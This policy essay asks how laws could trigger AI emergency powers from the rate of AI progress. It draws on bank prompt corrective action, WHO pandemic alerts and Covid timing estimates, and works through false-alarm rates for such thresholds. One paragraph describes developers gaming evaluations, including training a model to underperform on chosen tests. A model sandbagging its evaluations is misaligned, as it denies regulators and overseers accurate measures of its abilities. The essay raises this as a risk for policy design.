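In the 1980s American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the delay increased the eventual losses. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, which ties regulators' powers to a bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and their insurer do. A bank whose total capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets must submit a recovery plan and limit its growth. Below 6%, the regulator must take at least one harsher step, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its directors. Once tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, the regulator normally has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship, or to explain why another course is better.

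The regulator checks the bank's ratios and the statute largely determines what happens next, without anyone having to prove that the bank is about to fail. This gives the bank's friends in government less chance to delay action. The limit on growth is also a useful precedent for AI, because it slows a weak bank down without closing it.

The system works less well when trouble comes quickly. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) found that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 crisis, partly because capital is a lagging indicator. Silicon Valley Bank was in the top capital category shortly before it failed in March 2023, when customers withdrew about $42 billion in a day. An AI index could miss a sudden advance in the same way. It also lacks the main advantage of a capital ratio, a widely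 understood link between low capital and losses.

International health law has a better model for acting on a forecast. In 2024, World Health Organization member states amended the International Health Regulations to add a "pandemic emergency", a higher alert level than the existing international emergency. A disease can qualify if it is at high risk of spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, even if it has not yet done so. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them that July.

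The new alarm is easy to trigger partly because it does so little by itself. A trigger this forward-looking would be much harder to defend if it let one official close borders. The organisation's director-general can recommend measures but can't order a country to adopt them, and temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them.

The regulations also list a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that countries must report however few people are ill. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for AI. Its framework calls for escalation before anyone confirms an injury if a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone steals model weights, or if control of a model is lost. Under the framework, acting before harm is justified if there is little time to intervene,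 severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences. Accelerating progress is good evidence that there is little time to intervene, but almost no evidence that severe and irreversible harm is likely.

### Matching the trigger to the power

Milder powers can rest on weaker evidence, because using them needlessly does less harm. Anthropic's policy includes a similar possibility, that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards.

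| What officials can show | Type of trigger | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| A company develops frontier models | None needed | Require regular reports on capabilities and research speed |
| Progress is well above its usual pace | Rate | Send inspectors, demand unredacted data and order independent tests |
| A named dangerous capability may arrive before defences are ready | Projected time | Require stronger security and limit how the company uses new models in research |
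| A model has reached an early-warning level, and there is a credible route to serious harm | Early capability level | Pause a specified activity for a short time, with prompt review by a judge |

Reporting has to come first because the later triggers depend on it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a hypothetical company whose AI first made research two to three times as fast, then appeared to make it ten times as fast. Some employees were alarmed but didn't know whom in government to contact. The paper recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, an expert hotline and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. It also recommended agreeing in advance which events would activate an emergency plan.

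*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers a way to connect a trend to a particular danger. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case" arguing that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it within 24 hours. If the case relied on attackers needing two years to catch up, evidence that the pace of progress had doubled would weaken it. Officials could then demand stronger security without proving that an attack was near. The proposal covers only publicly released systems, so a legislature would have to extend it to internal models that speed up research.

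Some experts doubt that the upper steps would work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey of 24 American specialists, conducted over three rounds in early 2025. They rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising measures, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions as the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. They answered well before METR's measurements and the bills of 2026, so some might answer differently now. Their doubts are still a reason to make the reporting step useful by itself, in case Congress never enacts the others.

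### The cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of the harm done by waiting when a danger grows exponentially comes from the early months of Covid-19 in the United States. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, fitted an epidemic model to county data on infections, deaths and travel, then simulated what would have happened if the same control measures had begun earlier. The version they released in May 2020 compared the results with the roughly 65,000 deaths reported by May 3.

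| When control measures began | Estimated deaths by May 3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| When they did | 65,000 | None |
| One week earlier | 29,000 | 55% |
| Two weeks earlier | 11,000 | 83% |

Each week of waiting more than doubled the death toll. If an official had demanded another week of data in early March, they would have gained a little more certainty, but tens of thousands more people would have died.

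These estimates depend on the strong assumption that the measures would have worked just as well a week or two earlier, although people might have resisted them when far fewer had died. The count stops on May 3, so some of the deaths counted as avoided might only have been delayed. The simulation also left out any economic or social harm from acting earlier.

A larger problem with the analogy between Covid and AI is that doctors could estimate how many deaths would follow from more infections, but nobody has a similar estimate of the harm that follows from higher benchmark scores. Delay in responding to AI certainly reduces the time left to prepare. If progress is twice as fast as before, a three-month wait uses up six months of the preparation time the government thought it had. That loss grows steadily if the faster pace is constant, and explosively only if each generation of AI speeds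 up the next by more than the last. METR's estimate doesn't show which will happen, so a drafter should be careful about using the Covid figures to justify a pause.

### How often noise would trip the alarm

Waiting also reduces false alarms. For the index that rises 14 points a year, assume each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is close to what Epoch's published interval for the leading model implies. The law's trigger is a rise at double the usual rate.

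The usual rise over three months is 3.5 points, so the trigger is a rise of 7 points. An agency measures the rise by subtracting one score from another, and both contain errors. The standard deviation of the difference is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. If progress continues at its usual rate, noise has to add at least 3.5 points to reach the trigger, which is 1.24 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens in about 11% of checks.

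Over six months the usual rise is 7 points and the trigger is 14, so noise has to add at least 7 points to cause a false alarm. The error in the difference is still 2.8 points, because the agency is comparing just two scores. Noise therefore has to reach 2.47 standard deviations, which happens in about 0.7% of checks. An agency that checked five companies every six months would get about one false alarm every fifteen years, compared with about two a year if it checked them every three months.

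If progress has doubled in speed, a year's worth of ordinary progress will happen during the longer, six-month check. A trigger set at double the usual rate will also miss a real doubling half the time, because the expected rise equals the trigger and noise can push the measured rise below it. Setting the trigger at one and a half times the usual rate catches more real doublings but produces more false alarms.

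| Trigger | Time between scores | False alarms when progress is normal | Real doublings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the usual rate | 3 months | 11% | 50% |
| 2 times the usual rate | 6 months | 0.7% | 50% |
| 1.5 times the usual rate | 3 months | 27% | 73% |
| 1.5 times the usual rate | 6 months | 11% | 89% |
| 1.5 times the usual rate | 12 months | 0.7% | 99% |

A drafter could use two of these rows in one statute. The six-month check at one and a half times the usual rate would be good enough to justify an inspection, since it misses few doublings and a needless inspection does limited damage. For harsher measures, the agency could wait for the twelve-month check or find other evidence.

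Better measurement can replace some of the waiting. If the error in each score were 1 point instead of 2, the three-month check at double the rate would give as few false alarms as the six-month check does now. The agency could halve the error by averaging four independent tests, but AI benchmarks are rarely independent because they often share the same flaws. The example also assumes steady progress, whereas public scores jump when companies release new models. Scores from internal models would reduce that problem, but officials can get those scores only if companies have to report them.

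### The case against trajectory thresholds

The most basic objection is that fast progress is not in itself harmful. Faster AI research may bring better medicines as well as better weapons, and a trigger based on the rate of progress would respond to both in the same way. Slowing research also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. A law that delayed a cure by a year because an index had risen too fast would be hard to justify to the patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He also mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which is equally good evidence for the other side.

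This objection defeats the case for a pause based on speed alone. It is much weaker against inspections and disclosure, which need not delay any medicine. It also doesn't apply to the powers in the last two rows of the table, because both require officials to name a dangerous capability.

Companies can also manipulate the measurements. A developer near the limit could hold back its best scores, release two small improvements instead of one large one, or train a model to do worse on the chosen tests. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* compares this to multinationals that keep their tax avoidance just inside the law, and warns that policymakers will probably choose whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power. Gomez and colleagues add that where regulators haven't agreed on definitions, developers in effect set their own baselines. They also note that the companies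 that can see a hazard first have the least reason to report it. A threshold on research speed might even give a company a reason not to measure its speed.

Audits, penalties for false reports and protection for whistleblowers would help prevent manipulation. Using several measures would also help, since a company would find it harder to manipulate them all consistently. The statute could treat a company that refuses to measure as having crossed the reporting threshold. These safeguards wouldn't stop a determined company for long, but tax law has the same limitation and governments still collect most taxes.

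Using an outside organisation's index raises a separate legal problem. If a statute gave Epoch's or METR's number automatic legal effect, a private group could control when government powers apply. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court objected strongly to giving private parties power to regulate others. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court let a federal agency rely on a private company's calculations because the agency kept the final say. An AI agency could likewise use an outside index if it made the legal finding itself.

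The most worrying objection for a drafter is that the emergency might never end. If the law compares today's progress with the pace of 2024, a lasting acceleration will keep the trigger on permanently. Gomez and colleagues describe the same dilemma with harms that continue at a low level across a whole population. A trigger that counts these harms would always be on and so become meaningless, but one that excludes them would miss them completely. They propose that regulators watch for abnormal *changes* in a harm's rate, severity or distribution.

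That solution causes a different problem here, because if officials compare each quarter with the previous two years, a permanent jump to double speed will soon look normal. The warning will then stop, although the government still has only half as much time to respond as it did before the jump. A fixed baseline is therefore better for reporting, which can safely continue for years. For temporary restrictions, the law should require officials to check at each renewal whether the danger remains.

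### Expiry, fresh findings and ordinary law

An expiry date makes officials justify a restriction again if they want to keep it. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day final orders and the temporary recommendations in health law both work this way. But officials can renew an emergency out of habit, as they have with the American emergency over Iran, which has lasted more than 45 years. A stronger rule would end the restriction after two renewals unless the legislature voted to continue it. Each renewal should also require new evidence about the model, the safeguards and the route to harm. Another quarter of fast progress would not be enough, because officials already took fast progress into account when they issued the first order.

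If the fast pace lasts for years, the legislature has time to pass an ordinary statute, which removes the best reason for emergency powers. An ordinary statute does not require a showing of imminence and can apply to every company before anyone detects an acceleration. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies and "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

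A waiting period restrains a fast development cycle more than a slow one. If each generation takes 300 days to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 30%. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait could make the cycle four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Still, the rule would become more restrictive as research accelerated, and officials wouldn't have to measure the acceleration or predict where it would lead.

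Critics have good reason to distrust a limit designed by the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A uniform wait could protect Anthropic's lead, and a US-only wait could help foreign rivals. Congress would also have to decide what counts as using a model to improve its successor. An engineer who asks the new model to fix one line of training code has arguably done so, and a rule against this would be as hard to enforce as any benchmark.
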